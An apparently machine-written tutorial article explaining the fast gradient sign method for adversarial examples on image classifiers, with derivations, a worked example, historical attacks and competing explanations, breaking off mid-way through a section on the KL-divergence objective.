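# The fast gradient sign method and the KL-divergence objective for untargeted adversarial perturbations

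## Classifiers, input gradients and the first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed by a small amount so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, a classifier labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then gives a different label, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes such inputs with very little computation. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, and the attacker's goal can be written as maximising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities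 are from the correct label.

### From an image to a loss

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a grid of 784 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Laying the rows end to end and dividing every number by 255 turns the image into a vector $x$ of 784 values between 0 and 1. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a dataset used in much of the early work, have this format. Colour images work the same way, with three numbers per pixel. An image is therefore a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a small change to the image moves that point a short distance.

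A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$ (its weights) that takes $x$ and returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. They can be any real numbers, so a further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit.

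To compare this output with the truth, write the truth in the same format. If the image belongs to class 1, its one-hot label is $e_y = (1, 0, 0)$: all the probability on the true class, none anywhere else. The cross-entropy between a label $q$ and a prediction $p$ is $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$. With a one-hot label every term but one drops out, and the loss is simply

$$L = -\log p_y ,$$

minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. In the example that comes to 0.41. Suppose a change to the image swaps the top two logits. The true class now gets 0.245, the loss rises to 1.41, and the prediction is wrong. A higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer, but past $\log K$ it must: the true class then has less than $1/K$ of the probability, so some other class has more.

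### The gradient with respect to the input

Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, averaged over many labelled images. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss backwards through the layers, computing, for each quantity along the way, how much the loss would change if that quantity changed slightly. Training keeps the derivatives for the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

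The loss depends on the pixels as well as the weights, so the chain rule can be carried back through the first layer to the input. This gives the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which has one number per pixel. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, describes the attack as adjusting the input to raise the loss while leaving the weights alone. If the derivative at some pixel is −3, darkening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. The figure is approximate because the derivative describes the loss only close to the current input.

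All of this costs one pass forwards through the network and one pass back. It does require the weights, though.

### How large a change, and what kind of attack

The perturbation, $\delta$, is the change to the input. An attacker who could make any change could replace the image with a different one, so every attack uses some measure of the perturbation's size, usually one of three norms. For example, an image of three pixels might have the perturbation $\delta = (0.02, -0.03, 0.06)$.

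- The $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes: $0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11$.
- The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance: $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.06^2} = 0.07$.
- The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest single change: $0.06$.

The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in the chosen norm. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.06 allows $(0.06, -0.06, 0.06)$, since it doesn't limit how many pixels change. On a 784-pixel image, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ produces an $L_2$ distance of $28\varepsilon$. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, reports that $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ limits lead to a faint blur over all pixels, while an $L_1$ limit leads to strong changes in a few, like grains of salt and pepper. Goodfellow and colleagues chose $L_\infty$ because an image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the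 brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that, even if they affect every pixel.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any class other than $y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular class that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "ostrich". Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters, which are needed to compute an input gradient. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also includes knowledge of the training data in white-box access. White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST studies it mainly because it tests a system against the worst case.

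### Gradients against malware detectors

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before anyone tried it on deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace the field to work on spam filters in 2004. Those filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. To evade one, an attacker could find the words with the largest weights, then misspell those that indicated spam or add those that indicated legitimate mail, while keeping the message readable.

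By the early 2010s many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones, and there was some evidence that they did. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find) with a nonlinear kernel. Their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. But Biggio and Roli point out that this strategy was in effect designed for linear models, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would handle a better-aimed attack.

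The better-aimed attack came the same year, from a team that included both of them. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017), considered a detector with a score $g(x)$, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious sample $x^0$, their attacker solves

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max} .$$

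The attacker runs gradient descent on the input. Each small step lowers $g$, and if a step leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves the input back to the region's edge. This repeats until $g$ stops falling. The attacker goes as far onto the legitimate side as the region allows, instead of stopping just past the decision boundary, because a defender could catch an input near the boundary by shifting the threshold a little.

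In the PDF experiment, the team represented each file as a list of keyword counts. Deleting content tends to corrupt a PDF but adding to it is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts, and $d_{\max}$ was the maximum number of keywords added. The team set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. Linear SVMs then missed nearly all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. The gradient of a linear score is the weight vector, which is the same at every point, so the attack kept adding the highest-weighted keyword until that keyword's count reached its cap, then moved to the next.

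Neural networks seemed to do much better, and the reason they did is worth following through. For a network with one hidden layer and sigmoid units (which squash any number into the range from 0 to 1), the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g) \sum_k w_k \, h_k (1-h_k) \, v_{ki} ,$$

where $h_k$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ its weight on input $i$, and $w_k$ the weight that the final unit puts on it. Look at the factor $g(1-g)$. If the network is almost certain that a file is malicious, with $g = 0.999$, that factor is about 0.001 and the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Biggio and colleagues found exactly this kind of flat region: for most malicious files the descent stalled after a few steps. They then added a term that pulled the sample towards known legitimate files, and the attack evaded the networks far more often. Evading files had existed all along;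 the bare gradient just gave no direction towards them.

These experiments were small, with 500 training files and about 100 keywords per run, and the networks were shallow. They still showed that being hard to invert does not make a nonlinear model safe, because an attacker who can differentiate the model does not need to invert it. The attack also worked nearly as well when the attacker lacked the detector's parameters and trained a substitute on 100 samples that the real detector had labelled.

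### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while studying what deep image networks had learned, with no adversary in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change that would turn one class into another and expected it to visibly alter the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

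Their formal problem is a targeted one. Given an image $x$ with $m$ values, a classifier $f$ and a chosen wrong class $l$, find the perturbation $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

The last condition is the "box": every pixel must stay a legal pixel. The condition $f(x+r)=l$ makes the problem hard, because a class label jumps from one value to another and offers no slope to follow. So Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a smooth penalty:

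$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

The loss here refers to the target class $l$, so the attacker lowers it. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and making the network predict $l$. If $c is too large, the optimiser hardly moves the image; if it is too small, the image reaches class $l$ but changes more than necessary. The attacker therefore chooses $c$ by line search, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes as a search for the value that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance. For each value of $c$, the attack runs L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses its recent gradients to estimate how the function curves and choose its steps. This procedure would find the exact answer if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl), but neural network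 losses are not convex, so it finds an approximation.

This was slow because every step of L-BFGS needs at least one forward and one backward pass, every value of $c$ needs many steps, and every image needs several values of $c$. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) later timed the attack on a laptop without GPU acceleration. L-BFGS took from over 2 seconds to over 50 seconds per image, depending on the network, while FGSM took between 10 and 180 milliseconds on the same networks. The slowness hardly matters for a handful of demonstrations, but it matters a great deal for training that needs fresh adversarial examples at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues give the heavy computation as one reason such training had gone little further.

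Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, classify randomly chosen images as "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. For MNIST, they measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. A network with two hidden layers and a test error of 1.54% fell to zero accuracy on its own training images at an average distortion of 0.065, yet random noise of a larger size, 0.1, caused it no errors. About half the digits were classified correctly even under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. The errors therefore depended much more on the direction of the change than on its size. Many of the perturbed images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for.

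Szegedy and colleagues described a network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input, and adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling near an image would almost never hit. This would explain how a network can classify test images accurately and still fail on images very close to them. They also looked for instability in the network's layers. For each layer of AlexNet, they computed an upper bound on how much it can amplify a small change, and got values between 2.75 and 11. These bounds multiply from layer to layer, and the product of all eight is close to 800,000. They cautioned that large bounds don't show whether adversarial examples exist, although small ones would have ruled them out.

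Their own MNIST results already counted against the nonlinear account. They had also attacked plain softmax classifiers with no hidden layer, whose logits are a linear function of the pixels. The most lightly regularised of these fell to zero accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the two networks with hidden layers. It was about as easy to fool as they were, even though a linear model has no pockets and no stack of layers to amplify a perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues took this seriously and proposed the opposite explanation, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

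## How the fast gradient sign method computes a perturbation

If deep networks behave almost linearly, the loss near a given image is close to a linear function of the pixels. The maximum of a linear function over a small box has a simple formula, so an attacker has little need for a slow search like L-BFGS. Goodfellow and colleagues based the fast gradient sign method on this formula.

### From the gradient to the sign

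Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L$. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

The attacker cannot change $L(x)$, so what remains is

$$\max_\delta \; g \cdot \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The constraint limits each pixel separately ($|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$), and the sum has one term per pixel, so the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ without regard to the others. The term $g_i \delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and is as big as the budget allows. Doing this at every pixel gives

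$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted gain} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

The perturbation does not depend on the sizes of the derivatives. A pixel with a derivative of 0.001 moves as far as a pixel with a derivative of 5, because the budget applies to each pixel separately. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, a guide to a software library of attacks, print the update as $\varepsilon$ times the gradient, apparently omitting the sign function by mistake. Under that formula, the size of the change would depend on how steep the loss was, and $\varepsilon$ would no longer be the budget.

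Under an $L_2$ or $L_1$ budget, a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the rest. For $L_2$, $g \cdot \delta$ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the best perturbation points along $g$. For $L_1$, a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget at every pixel, so the best perturbation changes only the pixel whose derivative has the largest magnitude.

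| Budget | Best perturbation for the linear problem | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$ | $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$ |
| $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$ | $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$ |
| $\|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_k)$ at the pixel $k$ with the largest $\lvert g_k\rvert$, zero elsewhere | $\varepsilon \|g\|_\infty$ |

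### The steps in practice

```
input:  image x with values in [0, 1], true class y,
        trained model with weights θ, budget ε

1.  z  = logits of the model at x
2.  p  = softmax(z)
3.  L  = -log p[y]
4.  g  = derivative of L with respect to x, holding θ fixed
5.  δ  = ε · sign(g)              (with sign(0) = 0)
6.  x' = clip(x + δ, 0, 1)
output: x'
```

The last step is clipping, which sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1 so that the result is still an image. For example, a pixel at 0.95 that would increase by 0.1 stops at 1. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, every pixel still changes as much as the budget and the valid range together allow, so the clipped perturbation solves the linear problem with both constraints. Under an $L_2$ or $L_1$ budget, clipping wastes part of the budget that could go to other pixels. Clipping matters most on MNIST, where most of each image is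 black and black pixels cannot be made darker.

Many networks take shifted and rescaled inputs, which makes it easy to apply $\varepsilon$ on the wrong scale. The MNIST network that Inkawhich attacks receives each pixel value minus 0.1307, divided by 0.3081. Adding $\varepsilon$ to these rescaled values would change the original pixels by only about $0.31\varepsilon$. Inkawhich's code therefore converts the image back to the 0-to-1 scale, adds $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$, clips, and rescales again. It can use the gradient with respect to the rescaled input because dividing by a positive number does not change signs.

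FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged if its derivative is exactly zero, because any change between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ gives the same predicted gain in the linear problem. This can happen in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, if a pixel influences the logits only through units with negative input. A few such pixels have little effect, but if every derivative is zero, FGSM returns the original image, even when adversarial examples lie within the budget.

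### A four-pixel example

Take an image of four pixels, $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, and a classifier with three classes and no hidden layer. Its logits are $z = Wx$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The true class is 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The forward pass gives logits of 1.5, 1.0 and 0, and probabilities of 0.547, 0.332 and 0.122. The classifier correctly predicts class 1, with a loss of $-\log 0.547 = 0.604$.

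For the backward pass, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, here $(-0.453, 0.332, 0.122)$. Raising the true class's logit lowers the loss, and raising either of the others increases it. The chain rule carries this back through the weights:

$$g = W^\top (p - e_y) = (-1.238,\; 1.116,\; -1.029,\; 0.453) .$$

The first entry, for instance, is $2 \times (-0.453) + (-1) \times 0.332 + 0 \times 0.122$. The remaining steps use only the signs of the entries, which give $\delta = (-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ and a new image $x' = (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6)$. No pixel is near the edge of the valid range. The logits are now 1.0, 1.4 and 0.2, and the probabilities are 0.340, 0.507 and 0.153, so the classifier switches to class 2.

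The loss has risen to 1.079, a gain of 0.475. The linear approximation predicted a gain of $\varepsilon\|g\|_1 = 0.1 \times 3.84 = 0.384$. The prediction was too low because the cross-entropy of a linear classifier is convex in $x$, so its tangent line at one point lies below it elsewhere. In a deep network the loss can curve either way, so the prediction can also be too high.

FGSM also happened to find the worst perturbation in the box. The loss depends only on how far the logits of classes 2 and 3 exceed that of class 1. The pixel weights are $(-3, 3, -2, 1)$ for the first difference and $(-2, 1, -3, 1)$ for the second. Their signs match at every pixel, so a single $\delta$ maximises both differences. With other weights, brightening a pixel might raise one difference and lower the other. The sign of the gradient would then depend on which effect on the loss was stronger at the starting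 image, and that sign can be the wrong choice further away.

The predicted gain that a given $\varepsilon$ allows depends on the norm. The perturbation above has size 0.2 in $L_2$ and 0.4 in $L_1$. An attacker with an $L_2$ limit of 0.2 has a predicted gain of 0.402, and one with an $L_1$ limit of 0.4 would darken only the first pixel, from 0.5 to 0.1, for a predicted gain of 0.495. But with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the predicted gain under $L_1$ is only 0.124, a third of the gain under $L_\infty$.

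### What one step did in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the single step on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their targets were two linear classifiers and maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Target | $\varepsilon$ | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
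| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s from MNIST | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% without attack) | not given |

The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, a change that a person can easily see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that an MNIST pixel means either "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate changes of that size, and that people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

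The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is an invisible change to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a large network for classifying photographs, labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered image a gibbon. The attack used $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. This is a single image, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

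The damage also varies a good deal between networks. Inkawhich's convolutional network for MNIST correctly classifies 98.7% of the test images without an attack, 90.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 55.8% at 0.2, 32.5% at 0.25 and 16.5% at 0.3. At 0.25 it misclassifies about two thirds of the images, compared with nine tenths for the maxout network.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained these results with a dot product. Suppose a unit computes $w \cdot x$, with $n$ inputs and weights of average absolute size $m$. The perturbation $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ changes the unit's output by

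$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n .$$

No pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total change in the unit's output grows in proportion to the number of values. With an average weight magnitude of $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the output changes by 0.78 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, and by 151 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", in which the unit responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

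The same arithmetic explains why random noise has little effect. If each pixel moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most terms cancel and the typical change is about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. The aligned perturbation produces a change $\sqrt{n}$ times larger, or 28 times larger for an MNIST digit. Szegedy and colleagues had found such a gap when noise larger than their adversarial perturbations caused no errors.

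For logistic regression, the linear step gives the exact worst-case perturbation, even though the loss is curved. With the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$. It depends on the image only through the margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ and always rises as the margin falls. The worst perturbation is therefore the one that lowers the margin most, $-\varepsilon y\,\text{sign}(w)$, which lowers it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. So the 99% error on 3s and 7s is the worst case for that classifier at that budget, apart from any effect of clipping. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same simplification for any convex loss that falls as the margin grows, with a budget that can weight some directions more than others.

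Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are designed to be nearly linear. ReLU and maxout units are piecewise linear because this makes them easier to train, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to stay in the nearly straight middle of the sigmoid curve. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. The plots consisted of straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. Near-linearity could also explain why one network's adversarial examples often fool another, since networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights.

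A radial basis function (RBF) network is far from linear because it responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre, instead of to everything in a given direction. FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ still gave a shallow RBF network an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. Two other remedies did little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples aimed at it, and a classifier that had learned to model the images themselves had an error rate of 97.5%.

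### Objections to the linear account

The success of FGSM is direct evidence, at least in undefended networks, that the loss is close enough to linear near an image for a single gradient to point towards an error. A separate claim is that adversarial examples exist because of linearity in many dimensions. Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed this on three grounds in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

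Tanay and Griffin began with the growth in $n$. Both the change $w \cdot \delta$ and $w \cdot x$, which the perturbation has to overcome, grow with the number of pixels, and if they grow at the same rate, extra pixels give the attacker no advantage. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Misclassifying 99% of the digits took an $L_2$ perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. If $w \cdot x$ had stayed fixed while the number of pixels grew fiftyfold, the change needed per pixel would have fallen about fiftyfold.

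This shows that a larger $n$ isn't enough by itself. The argument could still hold for photographs, because enlarging a digit mostly repeats information that was already there, so $w \cdot x$ must grow at the same rate as $\varepsilon m n$. In an image with real extra detail, the positive and negative terms of $w \cdot x$ may partly cancel, making $w \cdot x$ grow more slowly than $\varepsilon m n$.

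Their second objection was a counterexample using images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black for one class and all white for the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separates them perfectly, with weights close to zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To reach the boundary between the classes, an attacker must turn the whole right half grey, changing each pixel there by about 0.5. A person would also find that image ambiguous. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet it has no adversarial examples in any useful sense. Goodfellow and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that linear behaviour in high dimensions is, in general, "sufficient to cause adversarial examples".

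Tanay and Griffin disputed that the linear results on MNIST are the same phenomenon as the panda example. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is visible and looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while the one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible in the image and looks like static when shown by itself.

Tanay and Griffin proposed boundary tilting instead. Training images vary hardly at all in some directions, so the data barely constrain how a classifier behaves along them. Suppose that one input, $x_1$, is $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other, while a second input, $x_2$, is always 0. The scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + 100x_2$ then classify the data identically, but with the second score, raising $x_2$ by just over 0.01 is enough to misclassify an example from the first class, because the boundary has tilted until it almost touches the data. Tanay and Griffin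 proved that for linear classifiers this tilt can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong with almost no loss of accuracy. In their SVM experiments, weak regularisation (little penalty on large weights) produced the tilt, so they treated the strongest adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), Kim, Seo and Jeon conjectured that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt in deep networks.

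Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that help classify new images, whereas patterns learned by overfitting should be useless there. For each CIFAR-10 training image, the researchers picked another class at random, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks randomly labelled. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

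In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so the features a person could see were consistently associated with the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that correlate with their target classes, even in photographs the network had never seen. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because they predict the label well but a small perturbation can reverse them.

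Ilyas and colleagues also doubted that linearity fully explains adversarial examples, because some of these examples violate local linearity and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Their data experiments give another reason for doubt. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set so that it contained mainly the features used by a robust network, then trained a new network on it normally. Under attack with an $L_2$ budget of 0.25, the new network kept 48.2% accuracy, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the original images. Both networks have near-linear units, so the training data evidently matter a great deal. The two explanations can still be compatible if the data determine which directions a network responds to and near-linearity allows a single gradient to find them. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes, and cite adversarial examples that another researcher built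 without any useful features.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, and says that the linear theory has trouble explaining why many-step attacks beat FGSM. This is a strong objection, because if the loss were linear across the box of allowed perturbations, FGSM would already have found the maximum and further steps could not increase the loss.

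Their own explanation concerns the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from noise and climbed the gradient to find images that a network assigns to a given class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10 to 20. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of the space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, down to about 250. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but the study did not test whether directly reducing the dimension makes a network robust, and a robust network must keep each class's region away from images of other classes in any case. An earlier result from the 2014 experiments may reflect something similar, since a maxout network assigned 98% of noise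 images to some digit with a probability above one half.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) applies the adding-up argument to features inside the network instead of pixels. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using feature directions that overlap slightly. Under this hypothesis, an attacker can activate many features by small amounts $\delta_i$, and each affects a target feature in proportion to their overlap $\epsilon_i$. The total effect, $\sum_i \delta_i \epsilon_i$, can be large even though every term is small, as in $\varepsilon m n$.

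Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in small models that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, and found that vulnerability generally rose with it. They measured vulnerability with a single $L_2$ gradient step after adding a little noise. They could not control superposition in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they looked for signs of it by counting the features active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and projects the perturbation back within the allowed limit after each. FGSM raised the count from 36 to 46 in the first layer, but this increase had almost disappeared by the last stage. A single step seems to exploit the overlaps between features near the input without building on them in later layers. *Adversarial Attacks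 Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) pursues the same idea, and notes that researchers do not yet know whether networks suppress this interference or use it.

Some current work assumes the linear account. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of how to alter images so that models cannot learn from them, uses the loss of accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is. Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images show that this measure can mislead. Their classifier is perfectly linear, yet FGSM with a small $\varepsilon$ would not lower its accuracy.

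### Repeating the linear step

FGSM's linear approximation of the loss gets worse as the budget grows. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) ran FGSM on a linear classifier and a deep one. Accuracy for ten-class logistic regression on MNIST was 92.7% without an attack, 85.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 16.6% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.1. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 50.7% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, but was still 20.9% at $\varepsilon = 64/255$, about a quarter of the brightness range. This is likely because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss that far away.

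The obvious remedy is to take a fresh gradient and solve the linear problem again. Frank–Wolfe methods, a family of optimisers from the 1950s, do this in a particularly direct way. With $g_k$ as the gradient at $x + \delta_k$, each round computes

$$v_k = \arg\max_{\|v\| \le \varepsilon} \; g_k \cdot v, \qquad \delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k v_k, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{2}{k+2} .$$

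The first part is the problem that FGSM solves, and Korotkova and Katrutsa list the same three closed-form solutions for $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ (with the signs reversed, because they write it as a minimisation). The second part averages the new solution with the old perturbation. An average of two perturbations within the budget is also within the budget, so unlike PGD, the method never has to project the image back into the budget.

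The first round of Frank–Wolfe has step size $\gamma_0 = 1$, so under an $L_\infty$ budget and starting from the clean image, it is exactly FGSM. In the second round, $\gamma_1 = 2/3$. A pixel's perturbation stays at the full $\varepsilon$ if its derivative has kept its sign, but moves from $+\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/3 - 2\varepsilon/3 = -\varepsilon/3$ if the derivative has changed from positive to negative. The later gradients thus correct the pixels that the first linear approximation moved in the wrong direction.

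Korotkova and Katrutsa were mainly interested in $L_1$ budgets, for which the solution to the linear problem changes a single value. One round changed one value per image, as the formula requires, and ten rounds changed 2.8 on average. With an $L_1$ budget of 64/255, ten rounds reduced ResNet-56's accuracy to 92.1%, while ten steps of PGD left it at 94.2%. Their tables put these figures next to the 20.9% for FGSM with an $L_\infty$ budget of 64/255, which is misleading because the two budgets allow very different amounts of total change. The $L_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 64/255 each, a total of about 771, while the $L_1$ budget caps the total at 0.25.

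## The untargeted objective as a divergence from the one-hot label

FGSM, Frank–Wolfe and PGD all need a function to climb, and so far that function has been the cross-entropy loss. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, restated Goodfellow's attack in a form that leaves the function open:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; D\big[\,q,\; p(x+\delta)\,\big]$$

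Here $p(x+\delta)$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities for the perturbed image, $q$ is a reference distribution over the classes, and $D$ is a non-negative function that measures how far the prediction is from $q$. Ideally $q$ would be the true label distribution for the image, but this is unknown, so Goodfellow and colleagues use the one-hot label $e_y$. The exact maximum generally has no closed form, so Miyato and colleagues approximate $D$ as linear in $\delta$. This gives the same $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ steps as before, with the input gradient of $D$ in place of that of the loss.

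In this formulation, the attacker has to choose a reference, a measure of distance $D$ and a norm. Miyato and colleagues later changed the reference in virtual adversarial training, which compares the new prediction with the model's original prediction instead of the label. If the reference remains the one-hot label, the choice of $D$ matters much less than one might expect.

### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

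The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a prediction $p$ from a reference $q$ is

$$\text{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} .$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\text{KL}(q\|p) = \underbrace{-\sum_i q_i \log p_i}_{H(q,p)} \; - \; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)}_{H(q)} ,$$

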